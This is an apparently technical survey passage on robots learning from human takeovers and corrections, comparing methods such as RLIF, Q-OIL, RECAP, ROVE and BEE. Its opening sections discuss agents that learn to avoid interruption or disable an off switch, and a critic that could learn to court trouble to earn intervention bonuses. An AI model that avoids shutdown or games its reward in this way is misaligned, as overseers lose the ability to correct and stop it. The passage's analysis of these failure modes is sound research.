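AI safety research has treated avoiding intervention as a fault to prevent. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) worry that a learning system might disable its off button if being switched off reduces its reward. They look for learners whose final policy doesn't depend on interruptions during training, so that the system doesn't try to prevent or cause them.

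In one example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting a box indoors and 1 for carrying one in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and brings it inside. These interruptions reduce the average reward for carrying a box to 0.5, less than the reward for sorting one, so the robot learns to stay indoors. This is another case of unintended learning, because the person wanted to protect the robot from the rain and did not object to it carrying boxes.

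Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary replacement of the robot's policy. A learner is safely interruptible if its own policy still approaches the best policy for a world without interruptions. This requires enough exploration, so the robot must sometimes ignore an interruption early in training, although the probability that it obeys rises towards 1.

Some common algorithms already have this property. Q-learning estimates the value of a step using the best action available next:

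$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Sarsa, another standard algorithm, updates its value estimates using the action the robot actually takes next, even if a person forced that action. Suppose the best next action is worth 1, the forced action is worth 0, and people interrupt half the time. Q-learning will value the next situation at 1, but Sarsa will value it at 0.5 and learn to avoid it. Orseau and Armstrong fix this by having Sarsa use an action drawn from the robot's own policy, even when a person has overridden it. Their proofs for both algorithms apply to environments with a finite number of situations and unlimited time to explore them.

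*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends the analysis to other cases in which something changes a robot's actions. Langlois and Everitt found that some algorithms completely ignore the changes, while others try, to varying degrees, to avoid changes that reduce reward.

Using an off-policy algorithm doesn't make RLIF safely interruptible. Forced actions need not change the policy Q-learning learns, because the task reward stays the same, but RLIF makes intervention part of the reward. The better the algorithm maximizes that reward, the more it avoids intervention. Luo and colleagues report no attempts to block or evade the operator, though a robot has little opportunity to do so in a five-second peg insertion.

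The two aims conflict because they start from different assumptions about the robot's task reward. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the robot already has a correct one, so an interruption can only distort what it learns, whereas Luo and colleagues assume that it has none, so interventions are the only evidence of what people want. A robot should learn from a person grabbing its arm because it is about to hit a laptop, but not from a person grabbing it because the shift is over. The timing of the takeover may look the same in both cases. Separate controls for correcting and pausing the robot would help, provided that people used them correctly and the software penalized the robot only for corrections.

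Teegavarapu and colleagues combine parts of both approaches by rewarding the person's actions during a takeover without penalizing the steps before it. With a single critic, this bonus would also raise the value of earlier steps and teach the robot to get into trouble so that someone would step in. They therefore train a second critic only on the task reward and use it for all estimates of future reward, so the bonus applies only to actions during the takeover. The bonus influences training less as takeovers become rarer. But the second critic needs a task reward, so the method can't replace RLIF when nobody has written one.

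## How people actually intervene, and what their errors teach the robot

Methods that learn from takeovers depend on assumptions about when people step in and how well they do once in control. Teegavarapu and colleagues checked several of these assumptions against recordings of real people. Eight participants, all familiar with remote control, each supervised a simulated robot arm on three tasks, such as picking up a can, for a total of 24 training runs and about 200,000 recorded steps. The arm was trained by reinforcement learning, and participants took over with a hand controller when they thought it was failing or making too little progress.

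The researchers also trained a reference policy for each task until it worked well. Its value functions let them score any situation (V*) and any action in it (Q*), so they could measure how good the robot's and the person's actions were.

### Stalled progress rather than single mistakes

Takeovers differed from other moments in the steps leading up to them, when V*, the optimal value of the robot's state, had levelled off or fallen. The robot's action at the moment of takeover scored almost the same, relative to the best available action, as its actions at other times. This held for every participant and every task. RLIF's theory predicts a lower score at takeovers, because it assumes that people step in when the robot's current action is clearly worse than they would accept.

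For example, a gripper may drift back and forth beside a can for a second. Each small movement loses almost nothing, but after ten of them the robot is no closer to picking up the can, and someone takes over. The study's protocol may have encouraged this pattern, since it describes takeovers as a response to failure or insufficient progress.

Data from people who physically corrected a Kinova arm also suggest that history matters. Wang and Fitzgerald predicted the time of each correction from a series of estimated values leading up to it. Shuffling the values made the predictions worse for five of their six models. A steady decline in value predicted the timing better than a rise to a peak followed by a drop, and better than a version of MILE adapted to the same data.

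But distance from the goal is a poor proxy for progress. In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, removing distance from the model's inputs improved most of the predictions, while removing path efficiency made several worse. The Kinova arm followed smooth planned paths even when heading for the wrong hole, so people probably saw few stalls. What prompts a takeover may depend on how a particular robot fails.

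### What simulated supervisors get wrong

Experiments with people are slow, so researchers usually develop these methods with simulated supervisors. Teegavarapu and colleagues turned their finding into a rule for when a simulated supervisor intervenes. The supervisor compares the current V* with its value k steps earlier. If the change is below a threshold δ, the supervisor takes over with probability α. Otherwise, it takes over with probability β.

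The researchers chose k and δ to fit the recorded takeovers, and set α and β from how often people stepped in. The best fit looked back nine steps and used δ = −0.158. Because δ is negative, the rule detects when the robot is doing worse than before, not when it has only paused. The table compares the rule's predictions with those of two other rules on recordings not used in the fitting.

| Rule | Predicted takeovers that were real | Real takeovers that the rule predicted |
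|---|---|---|
| Stalled progress | 17.5% | 60.6% |
| Bad single action | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Random, at the human rate | 8.4% | 8.4% |

Even the best rule is wrong about five times out of six when it predicts a takeover, but it was much better at predicting which learning methods would work with real people. Four participants supervised six methods on two of the tasks, for 48 runs, and the researchers ranked the methods by final success rate. They then repeated the comparison with simulated supervisors, whose corrections came from a partly trained policy that succeeds about 50% to 70% of the time.

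With the stalled-progress rule, all six methods ranked in the same order as they did with people, a rank correlation of 1. The other rules produced different orders. A supervisor that reacted to single bad actions favored HG-DAgger, while random takeovers favored a method that simply adds people's actions to the data for reinforcement learning.

A researcher can therefore change which method performs best by changing the simulated supervisor. RLIF and MILE were each simulated with supervisors that behaved as the method assumes, so the results show what the methods can do if people behave that way. With the four real participants, RLIF failed to learn within the 8,000 to 12,000 steps available, although it had worked on a real arm with Luo and colleagues' operator.

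The supervisor's skill matters too. When simulated corrections always succeeded, most methods learned quickly and HG-DAgger was competitive, but as the corrections got worse, the other methods fell further behind Q-OIL. Testing with a near-perfect simulated expert therefore makes imitation look better than it would with ordinary people.

The perfect match in rankings is limited evidence. With six methods, swapping two neighbours in the order would still leave the correlation at 0.94. Two of the six were versions of Q-OIL, and the researchers had fitted the rule to recordings of the same kinds of task. The rule also needs a good value function for the task, which is available in simulation but rarely for a new real-world task.

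### Late, missed and unnecessary corrections

People who push a robot's arm are often late as well. In *Ergodic Imitation with Corrections*, Pang, Anderson-Watson and Fitzsimons programmed errors into a Kuka arm's movements and asked eight people to correct them by hand. The arm put a peg in a hole, poured from a cup, or drew a square and erased it. People typically started pushing two to four seconds after the error began, and tended to react sooner to safety errors, such as collisions, than to task failures.

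At ten steps a second, this delay lasts 20 to 40 steps, which is longer than Expert Intervention Learning's 15-step window. The delay also causes RLIF to penalize later, harmless steps more than the original mistake. HG-DAgger, which uses an imitation loss, records its first action after the delay, so the policy learns how to recover from an advanced error but gets no example of how to avoid it.

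*When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026) shows how different the situations before and during a correction can be. Its robot applies learned corrections only when a classifier switches them on. When the classifier was trained on examples from within people's corrections, it never switched on the learned corrections in ten runs without human help. Evidently, a robot can learn what to do in a correction without recognizing when to do it. When the training examples came from just before the takeovers, the classifier switched the corrections on in all ten runs.

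Pang and colleagues used the delay. Their software treats the corrected path as an example to follow and the movement just before it as an example of what not to do. After one demonstration and four corrections, the method reduced the error in the angle of a carried cup by about 20% compared with learning from the corrected path alone. It assumes that the earlier movement was bad, which isn't always true.

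In the study of programmed errors, people pushed the arm for about as long when it made no error as when it did. They sometimes pushed harder during correct movements than during movements that failed the task. The researchers had told them what kinds of error to expect, so they may have been anticipating errors that never came. Losey and O'Malley used a force threshold to ignore accidental contact, but a threshold would not filter out these pushes.

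The force people used varied with the type of error in all three tasks, but the time they spent pushing varied clearly in only one. Force may therefore indicate how serious an error is, though part of the difference arises because the arm's motors resist, so an arm that is further off course takes more force to move back.

People's opinion of the robot also affects which errors they correct. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people supervised an arm that placed coloured blocks in matching holes. For half of the participants, 75% of the robot's planned movements would have succeeded without help, and for the other half, 25% would have.

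| | Competent robot | Weak robot |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that people didn't correct | 2.8% | 11.3% |
| Successes that people corrected anyway | 9.8% | 2.0% |

When the arm took direct paths, people corrected the competent robot earlier, with 14% of its path left on average, compared with 5% for the weak one. The researchers had expected people to trust the competent robot and let more of its errors pass. They suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and give a weak one the benefit of the doubt.

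Wang and colleagues consider missed corrections more harmful than unnecessary ones, because an unnecessary correction still shows the robot a correct way to place the block. This reasoning holds for an imitation loss, but software that penalizes the step before each takeover will penalize a good action when the correction was unnecessary.

Missed corrections do the most harm when the software treats silence as approval. The rates in the table imply that about a quarter of the weak robot's uncorrected attempts were failures, compared with about 1% of the competent robot's. The paper reports these shares as 4.1% and 7.1%, but its other figures don't seem to support them. If the table is right, silence is least reliable as a sign of success early in training, when the robot still fails often.

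The study also tested a common assumption in objective learning, that people trade precision against effort. People who pushed harder or longer made more precise corrections, but the relationship was weak.

### Hesitant corrections

People often control the robot less well during a takeover than when they demonstrate the whole task. Teegavarapu and colleagues measured this with the ratio

$$\text{suboptimality}(s,a) = \frac{n(s,a)}{n(s,a^*)}$$

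Here n(s,a) is the number of steps needed to finish the task after action a if everything goes perfectly from there, and a* is the best action. The researchers estimated n from Q*, since a single reward at the end is discounted once for each remaining step. A perfect action scores 1. Actions averaged 1.91 in demonstrations and 3.16 in takeovers.

During 83% of takeovers, the robot made slower progress than the reference policy would have, and in 30.1% it moved further from success. People's actions were still better than the robot's in 52% to 70% of cases, depending on the person. Their corrections were therefore useful on average, but not reliable enough to copy as correct answers. Takeovers start when the robot is already in difficulty, so the poor progress doesn't necessarily mean that people were careless.

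*Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* describes a task in which a robot arm hangs a decorative knot on a small hook. Human operators picked up the knot in much the same way each time, but their movements varied widely in the parts that needed precision. As more poor corrections entered the data, HG-DAgger's success rate fell to 40%.

A robot trained with an imitation loss learns a person's pauses as slow movement. If a person near the hook moves at 2 centimetres a second half the time and pauses the other half, a network that averages similar examples will move at 1 centimetre a second. Reinforcement learning with a reward for finishing can correct this. With a discount factor of 0.99, a success 50 steps away is worth 0.61 and one 100 steps away is worth 0.37, so the critic assigns a higher value to the faster movement. RLIF on its own has no reward for finishing,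 so it scores fast and slow attempts equally if nobody steps in.

The paper's method, SiLRI, combines copying with a task reward. It lets the policy depart further from the person's average action where the person's actions vary more. Copying therefore dominates when the arm picks up the knot, and the reward has more influence near the hook. SiLRI reached 100% success on the knot task after an hour. In another test, a skilled and an unskilled operator each taught an arm to push a T-shaped block. SiLRI's success rate averaged about 74% in the last ten minutes of training, while HG-DAgger reached 63% and its results depended more on who was teaching.

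### Rival strategies and operators who disagree

A competent correction can still conflict with what the robot is learning. Teegavarapu and colleagues compared people's actions with those of the finished policies in the same situations, and found that the policies' actions were different and had values at least as high. People and policies both succeeded about 70% to 80% of the time. The researchers conclude that people and policies often used different solutions, such as grasping an object from the left or from the right. This evidence is indirect, since the gap in value could also arise because people acted less well.

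The effect is easier to see when several people teach the same robot. In *Eliciting Compatible Demonstrations for Multi-Human Imitation Learning*, Gandhi, Karamcheti and colleagues (2022) trained a base policy on one skilled operator's demonstrations, then retrained it with added demonstrations from one of four operators. The table shows success rates for the most and least helpful additions.

| Training data | Square nut on peg | Round nut on peg | Hammer in drawer |
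|---|---|---|---|
| Base operator's demonstrations | 38.7% | 13.3% | 24.7% |
| With the most helpful additions | 54.3% | 26.7% | 38.0% |
| With the least helpful additions | 27.3% | 7.3% | 4.0% |

On the two nut tasks, the operator who had supplied the original data made the most helpful additions. Differences in skill may explain part of the gap, but style mattered too. One person moved across the table and then down to the nut, while another moved down and then across.

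If half of the examples steer left around an object and half steer right, a network trained to minimize squared error may average them and send the arm straight into the object. Gandhi and colleagues also tried a network that can represent several alternative actions and one that remembers earlier steps, but neither reliably solved the problem.

A critic with a task reward works better because it can estimate the value of both routes and choose one. Penalizing takeovers causes more problems. Suppose two operators share the work equally, and one always interrupts grasps from the left while the other always interrupts grasps from the right. Each grasp then gets an average penalty of −0.5, although both work. Updating an objective can cause a similar problem. If one person's pushes raise the weight on closeness to the table by 0.3 and another's lower it by 0.3, the robot ends up with a weight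 that suits neither person.

Gandhi and colleagues try to prevent the conflict while people are still demonstrating. Their software scores each new action by how well it agrees with the existing policy π:

$$M(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 - \min\left(\dfrac{(\pi(s)-a)^2}{\lambda},\, 1\right) & \text{if } s \text{ is familiar} \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The tolerance λ is the most disagreement allowed. A situation counts as familiar if five networks trained on the original data predict similar actions. The software shows people examples of the original style, marks incompatible actions in red as they work, and rejects demonstrations that contain too many.

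In a test with a real robot arm, a policy slid a fried egg from a pan onto a plate in 60% of attempts. After four people each added five demonstrations without guidance, the average success rate fell to 30%. With guidance, the same people's demonstrations raised it to 85%. They always did the guided session second, so practice may account for some of the improvement. In a simulated task with separate groups, results were also better with guidance, but the difference was smaller (15.7% compared with 9.6%).

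This measure can reject the corrections a robot most needs. If a policy confidently carries mugs too high, a person who lowers one will get a low score, because the software can't distinguish an arbitrary difference in style from a real preference. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the original data reflect the right preferences.

Takeovers may cause fewer conflicts than complete demonstrations. In a small HG-DAgger test on the round-nut task, new data never reduced success below the base policy's 13.3%, even without guidance. Gandhi and colleagues note that people stepped in only at a few critical moments, such as picking up the nut.

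### Rewarding the help but not the mistake

Q-OIL uses corrections to suggest what the robot should try, and relies on a task reward to determine what works. The software records every step and adds a small bonus b to the reward for steps where the person was in control. It then trains two critics:

$$Q_{\text{task}}(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\, Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')$$

$$Q_{\text{opt}}(s,a) \leftarrow r + b + \gamma\, Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')$$

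For the robot's own steps, b is zero. The policy learns to choose actions that the optimistic critic, Q_opt, scores highly. A weaker term in the training loss also encourages the policy to copy the person's actions.

Both critics use Q_task to estimate future reward. Suppose a mistake leads to a 20-step takeover, with b = 0.025 and γ = 0.99. A single critic would add up the discounted bonuses and credit the mistake with about 0.45, nearly half the value of a success worth 1. With two critics, each of the person's actions gains 0.025 and the mistake gains nothing. A hesitant takeover also doesn't get more credit for lasting longer.

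Teegavarapu and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a 20-by-20 grid, where a single critic overestimated the value of squares throughout and the resulting policy got stuck. On the simulated arm, raising the bonus from 0.01 to 0.5 left success stable with two critics but lowered it with one.

This design suits the errors people make. The software doesn't mark any steps as bad when a person takes over, so a late takeover doesn't lead it to mark the wrong ones. If the person uses a different strategy from the robot's, that strategy gets a bonus, but the robot's own solution keeps the value it earned from the task reward. However, if a person always tilts the cup while moving it, the tilt gets the bonus too, and only a task reward that measures tilt would discourage it.

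In the study with four participants, Q-OIL had the highest success rates on both simulated tasks and needed fewer interventions than the other methods. One operator also used it to teach a real Franka arm to put a pen in a bowl, unbutton a shirt and insert a peg. The paper reports success rates 10% to 50% higher than the other methods', with almost 30% less human effort.

The researchers also used Q-OIL to improve a vision-language-action model, a large pretrained policy that maps camera images and an instruction to robot actions. They compared it with a method that combines reinforcement learning and copying but gives no bonus. The model trained with Q-OIL put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 15 of 30 attempts, while the one trained with the other method never succeeded. The operator intervened 17 times while training with Q-OIL on this task and 36 times with the other method. The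 model poured coffee beans from a test tube in 7 of 10 attempts after training with Q-OIL and 3 of 10 with the other method, but with so few attempts, the difference could be due to chance.

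## Fine-tuning large pretrained robot policies on interventions

Q-OIL started with a vision-language-action model (VLA) pretrained on many other recordings before anyone corrected it. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) pretrained such a model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots. Extra demonstrations then teach the model a particular job. According to Physical Intelligence (2025), the company that built π∗0.6, demonstrations easily get a robot to succeed about half the time, but rarely every time.

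Developers fine-tune a pretrained policy in repeated rounds, as *ALOE* (2026) describes for a phone-handling task. The robot attempts the task while a person watches. If it is about to drop the phone, the person takes over and the attempt ends early. If it gets stuck, the person resets the scene to the point of failure and demonstrates how to finish. The software stores everything, including the failures. Once it has about 50 successful attempts, it retrains the policy and the next round begins. People intervene often in the early rounds and less as the policy improves.

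The resulting record mixes good and bad robot actions with human actions of uneven quality. Methods differ mainly in how they sort it.

### Two forerunners

Sirius, introduced in *Robot Learning on the Job* (2022), retrains a robot by behavioural cloning while it works, and weights each recorded action according to whether the person or the robot was in control. This resembles the weighted regression of Mandlekar and colleagues. The weights set how much a correction counts, but Sirius never checks whether the correction was good. Someone also has to watch the robot constantly, a problem the paper leaves for future work.

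*ARMADA* (2025) adds automatic failure detection. After two rounds of fine-tuning, its intervention rate had fallen by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 for Sirius, but ARMADA started from a higher rate and so had more room to fall. Intervention rates are also an ambiguous measure. Gao and colleagues point out that withholding necessary help can make a robot less safe or leave its task unfinished. The rate can also fall without any learning from corrections. For example, Physical Intelligence halved the number of interventions per load of laundry by adding a partner company's data to pretraining.

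HIL-SERL (*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, 2024) uses human takeovers as data for reinforcement learning. *BEE* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) explains how this kind of learning handles the data. The software stores every step in one collection and copies the person's steps into a second. Each training batch takes half its samples from each, so if the person made 10% of the steps, about 55% of the samples are human actions. A critic trained on a task reward then estimates which actions are worth repeating, so the policy doesn't have to copy the person.

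HIL-SERL trains a new policy for each task without using a VLA. When Zhao and colleagues tested it on two tasks with a limit of 45 or 90 attempts, it never succeeded, and the operator had to control the robot more than 90% of the time. They acknowledge that this is far too few attempts for a policy that starts from scratch.

### How RECAP labels actions

The method behind π∗0.6, called RECAP, needs a person to label each whole attempt as a success or a failure. The software turns this label into a reward for every step:

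$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{at the end of a successful attempt} \\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{at the end of a failed attempt} \\ -1 & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

C_fail is a large number. During a successful attempt, the total future reward is minus the number of steps left. A value function learns to predict this total from the camera images and the instruction. Its prediction rises towards zero as the robot makes progress and drops when something goes wrong.

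Physical Intelligence gives the example of a robot that picks up an espresso machine's portafilter, the handle that holds the ground coffee, at the wrong angle. The robot fails later, when it tries to insert the portafilter. A good value function drops at the grasp, where the robot made the mistake. RLIF would put its largest penalty on the step just before the takeover, which would probably come during the insertion.

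The software then calculates each action's advantage, which measures how much better or worse things went than the value function predicted:

$$A_t = \sum_{i=t}^{t+N-1} r_i + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

V(o_t) is the predicted value of the robot's observation at step t, and N is 50 steps, or one second. Suppose the value function predicts that 600 steps remain. If it predicts 530 a second later, the advantage is −50 − 530 + 600 = 20, because the robot made 70 steps' worth of progress in 50 steps. If it predicts 590, the advantage is −40.

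Actions whose advantage is above a threshold get the text label "Advantage: positive", and the rest get "Advantage: negative". Amin and colleagues usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the data from the robot's own attempts is positive. For folding T-shirts and shorts, where the policy was already reliable but slow, they lowered the share to 10%. A positive label therefore means an action was good compared with the robot's other recent actions, so even a batch of poor attempts will contain some positive labels.

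The VLA trains on all the actions, good and bad, with the label as an extra input. When the robot works, the software always supplies the positive label. The researchers leave the label out of 30% of the training examples, so the model also learns how often each action occurs regardless of quality. The software can then exaggerate the difference:

$$\hat{\pi}(a \mid o) \propto \pi(a \mid o)\left(\frac{\pi(a \mid o, \text{positive})}{\pi(a \mid o)}\right)^{\beta}$$

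Suppose the data contain 100 examples of each of two ways to grasp a cup, and 60 of the first kind are positive but only 20 of the second. The policy chooses the first grasp 75% of the time with β = 1 and 90% of the time with β = 2.

RECAP marks all human corrections as positive, whatever the value function predicts. If an operator adds 40 corrections that use the second grasp, both grasps have 60 positive examples, and the policy with β = 1 will choose each grasp half of the time. Amin and colleagues consider this labeling reasonable if experts always give good corrections, but they acknowledge that taking over disrupts the robot and that even experts can't guarantee consistent quality.

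### What RECAP achieved

The two-armed robot's tasks were folding laundry, making espresso and assembling cardboard boxes. The table shows how many attempts the team recorded on each.

| Task | Attempts without corrections | Attempts with corrections |
|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 300 in each of two rounds | None |
| Varied laundry | 450 | 287 |
| Double espresso | 414 | 429 |
| Boxes | 600 in each of two rounds | 360 in each of two rounds |
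| One T-shirt, collar facing up | About 1,000 | 658 |

Compared with a model fine-tuned only on demonstrations, the final model completed more than twice as many espressos and items of varied laundry per hour, and failed about half as often on those tasks. It succeeded at least 90% of the time on everything except varied laundry. The rate of box assembly fell after the first round, then doubled in the second.

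The number of T-shirts and shorts folded per hour rose by 50% without any corrections. Practice with success labels can therefore produce a large gain by itself, and the published results don't show how much corrections added on the other tasks. RECAP did much better than two other reinforcement-learning methods on the same data, but the 2025 paper doesn't compare it with plain imitation of the takeovers.

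In the collar test, an attempt counted as successful only if the T-shirt's collar was centred and facing up. After two rounds, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. Amin and colleagues write that it learned this without any intervention data, but their appendix lists 280 and 378 episodes of corrections for the same test. The result shows that RECAP can remove a specific mistake, but not that it can do so without corrections.

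### ROVE and hesitant takeovers

Marking every correction as positive is riskier when the robot is hard to control. *ROVE* (2026) describes a humanoid with dexterous hands, built by XPENG Robotics. The operator wears a virtual-reality headset and moves the robot through motion capture. Before taking over, the operator has to match the robot's pose, and the match is never perfect. Even skilled operators begin a correction by hesitating or pulling the hands back.

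ROVE therefore divides each attempt with a takeover into the robot's own movement, the operator's adaptation and the recovery. The reward is similar to RECAP's, with an extra penalty of 500 at the end of the adaptation. If the recovery takes another 200 steps, a state just after that point has a value of about −200, and one just before it has a value of about −700. Without the penalty, a robot's mistake followed by a successful recovery would lower the value only as much as a short delay.

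ROVE also trains the value function to be optimistic. Ordinary training would make it predict the average result, which hesitant recoveries lower. ROVE's training loss instead gives a weight of 0.7 to errors where the result was better than predicted and 0.3 to errors where it was worse. If half of the recoveries from some situation are worth −100 and half −300, the value function predicts −160 instead of −200. A slow recovery is then worse than predicted, so the software is more likely to label its actions negative, even though a person performed them. The top 30% of actions get the positive label.

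Because the value function takes images and an instruction but no robot actions, it can also learn from videos of people. For each task, the team recorded 180 videos of people doing the job with their own hands, and half of the videos show failures.

| | Erase a whiteboard | Put bread in a toaster |
|---|---|---|
| Initial demonstrations | 225 | 220 |
| New attempts over three rounds | 232 | 270 |
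| Share of time under human control | 25.5% | 4.5% |
| Success rate before | 45.0% | 56.7% |
| Success rate after | 80.0% | 86.7% |

The final policy erased 16 of 20 marks and inserted the bread in 26 of 30 trials. A policy trained on the takeovers by plain imitation, as in HG-DAgger, did worse on both tasks than one trained only on demonstrations, and often moved hesitantly. RECAP did better than imitation but had a lower average success rate than ROVE. This version of RECAP used ROVE's reward and marked corrections as positive only after the adaptation ended.

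Where the penalty falls also seems to matter. In a version whose value function had a horizon of 50 steps instead of the standard 16, moving the penalty to the start of the takeover lowered success at erasing from 65% to 50%. With one trial for each of 20 marks, this is a difference of only three marks. The standard version reached 80%, but it differs from the 50% version in both horizon and penalty placement, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of placement.

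### BEE and the consistent parts of a correction

A person helping a robot plug in a charger may turn one joint almost the same way every time but vary quite freely how they turn another. RECAP and ROVE give a whole stretch of movement a single label, whereas Zhao and colleagues look at each dimension of the action separately.

Their method, BEE, leaves the VLA unchanged and trains a small network to adjust the actions it proposes. A second network, the correction model, learns from takeovers to predict how a person would change each proposal. For every dimension i, such as one joint's position at one moment, it predicts the corrected action â_i and the spread of people's corrections, σ_i. The software measures the policy's distance from the predicted correction as

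$$\rho = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\frac{(a_i - \hat{a}_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2}$$

where a_i is the policy's action and D is the number of dimensions. The policy learns to choose actions that a critic scores highly and that stay near the VLA's proposal, while a penalty discourages ρ from exceeding a limit, 0.3 on the phone-charging task.

Suppose there are two dimensions, with spreads of 0.1 and 0.5, and the policy differs from the predicted correction by 0.2 in both. The first contributes 4 to the sum and the second only 0.16, so ρ is 2.08, well over the limit. If the policy reduces its difference in the first dimension to 0.05, ρ falls to about 0.2, and the second dimension doesn't need to change. SiLRI also constrains the policy less where people's corrections vary, but it applies the same strength to every dimension.

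In the phone-charging task, the spread of people's corrections varied about threefold across the arm's seven joints, which supports the idea. But BEE will also copy an operator's accidental habits, and it will copy more consistent habits more closely.

Each real task used about 20 episodes of corrections collected in advance and 70 more attempts with a person watching. The simulated task used 25 attempts after the initial corrections. The table compares BEE with the fine-tuned VLA it started from and with RLT, a Physical Intelligence method that also trains a small policy alongside an unchanged VLA. Each success rate comes from 60 trials.

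| Task | VLA before | RLT | BEE | Share of BEE's training under human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug in a phone charger | 90.0% | 58.3% | 100.0% | 12.2% |
| Hang a snack packet | 0.0% | 21.7% | 85.0% | 17.0% |
| Align a cloth with a frame | 36.7% | 73.3% | 90.0% | 65.3% |
| Place a bowl (simulated) | 28.3% | 76.7% | 90.0% | 27.4% |

On the charger and the cloth, these rates cover only the last, delicate part of the task. Zhao and colleagues wrote their own version of RLT because no public one existed. With about three times as much data, RLT reached 96.7% on the charger.

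Plain imitation of the corrections with DAgger reduced success on the charger from 90% to 63.3%. ROVE found a similar decline on a different robot. In both cases, imitation was a baseline competing with the team's own method, but the agreement suggests that imitating takeovers can damage a VLA that has already learned from hundreds of cleaner demonstrations.

### Who decides what counts as success

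In all three methods, the reward depends on the developers' definition of success. Amin and colleagues have raters judge several aspects of each attempt and combine the answers into one label. In ROVE, bread counts as inserted if it is fully in the slot and stable. For most of BEE's tasks, an operator presses a button when the task is done. For the cloth task, software checks whether the cloth's outline overlaps the target by more than 85%.

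Corrections can reflect a preference that the reward doesn't include. Suppose a robot carries a mug to a table in 300 steps along a high route, and a person keeps taking over to carry it along a lower route that takes 350. Both attempts count as successes, but the high route is faster, so it scores better under the rewards that RECAP and ROVE use.

RECAP would still mark the low movements as positive, because a person made them. But with 1,000 examples of high movements, 40% of them positive, 100 corrections would make up only a fifth of the positive examples, so the robot would usually still keep the mug high. ROVE might label the corrections negative because they slow the robot down. BEE would stay closer to what the person wanted if they always lowered the mug by about the same amount. However, its critic discounts later rewards, so it would also favour the faster route.

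To make any of these robots prefer a low route, the developer can add the mug's height to the definition of success, as Amin and colleagues did with the direction of the collar. The value function would then learn to predict failure when the mug is too high. The objective changes here because the developer redefined success, and the corrections mainly show the robot how to achieve it.

### Forgetting

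Fine-tuning on corrections can also erase what a model already knew. *RECALL* (Karli and Fitzgerald, 2026) measured this with a VLA on ten simulated household tasks. For five tasks on which the model did poorly, a detector flagged moments when it was uncertain, and an expert recorded how to finish the task from there. Before fine-tuning on these recoveries, the model succeeded 59.8% of the time across all ten tasks.

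| Training | All ten tasks | Five tasks with recoveries | Other five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recoveries only | 28.4% | 0.4% | 56.4% |
| Recoveries only, much smaller updates | 62.8% | 34.4% | 91.2% |
| Recoveries only, with protected parameters | 61.4% | 32.0% | 90.8% |
| Recoveries and all the original data | 72.4% | 49.2% | 95.6% |

Training on the recoveries alone nearly eliminated success on the tasks they were meant to improve. The recoveries began partway through a task, so they may have taught the model little about how to start one. Making smaller updates, or penalizing changes to the parameters that mattered most for earlier behaviour, prevented most of the forgetting but also most of the learning. Mixing the recoveries with the original data worked best. The recoveries helped in that mixture, since the same number of new demonstrations from the start of the tasks gave only 60.2%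 success.

These were not live takeovers, and no expert chose the moment or the task. But real takeovers also happen mostly at a few difficult moments, so they are likely to be similarly narrow.

*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026), however, argues that these models retain old skills well when they learn new ones. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports little forgetting when VLAs learn a series of tasks by reinforcement learning, but a lot when they learn by supervised fine-tuning instead. Supervised training raises the probability of every action in the data, however unlikely it was under the original model. Reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts rarely encounters an action with a probability of one in a thousand, but a human takeover may consist largely of such actions.

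RECAP may not get this protection. It uses rewards to choose the labels, but then trains the VLA by supervised learning on data that include the takeovers. Amin and colleagues restart each round from the pretrained model and train on all the data collected for the task so far, which they found useful for avoiding drift over several rounds.

Another common precaution is to change less of the model. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes forgetting to a training signal that is narrow compared with the variety of behaviour in the pretrained model. It reports that forgetting is reduced by LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. The ROVE team trains only the parts that output values and actions, and BEE leaves the VLA unchanged while training on corrections. But Zhao and colleagues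 had already fine-tuned that VLA separately for each task on 200 to 900 demonstrations, so some forgetting may have happened before the first correction.

All three teams tested each policy only on the task it was fine-tuned for, so their results don't show whether fine-tuning made it worse at other tasks.

### Narrow practice and skilled operators

A policy can also keep its old skills but improve only in the situations people corrected. In the collar test, the robot always folded the same orange T-shirt from the same flat starting position, so the 97% applies only to that shirt in that position. Physical Intelligence also reports that a robot trained with RECAP folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home for hours without interruption. This suggests that the training didn't limit the robot to familiar laundry, but without a comparable run by the earlier model, it doesn't show that the corrections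 helped in the new home.

These methods still depend on people who can control a robot well. In Zhao and colleagues' work, the operator controlled the robot for almost two thirds of BEE's training on the cloth, and the researchers leave multiple operators to future work. Their correction model is also less reliable in situations with few corrections, which provide little evidence of how much people vary.

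Physical Intelligence acknowledges that coaching depends on a person noticing the right moment and responding well, so it uses corrections for obvious mistakes and the robot's own practice for speed and fine detail. Practice also takes human work, since Amin and colleagues still need people to label the attempts and reset the scene. The researchers collected no corrections for T-shirts and shorts because the robot became hard to correct as it approached the speed of the expert who collected the data.

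## How to tell a corrected objective from corrected behaviour

After a person has pushed a mug down towards a table a few times, the robot carries it low. The robot may now have an objective that favours being close to tables, or one that favours being far from the lamp above this table, or it may have only changed its path and kept its old objective. The motion would look the same in all three cases until someone rearranged the room.

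### Different objectives, same behaviour

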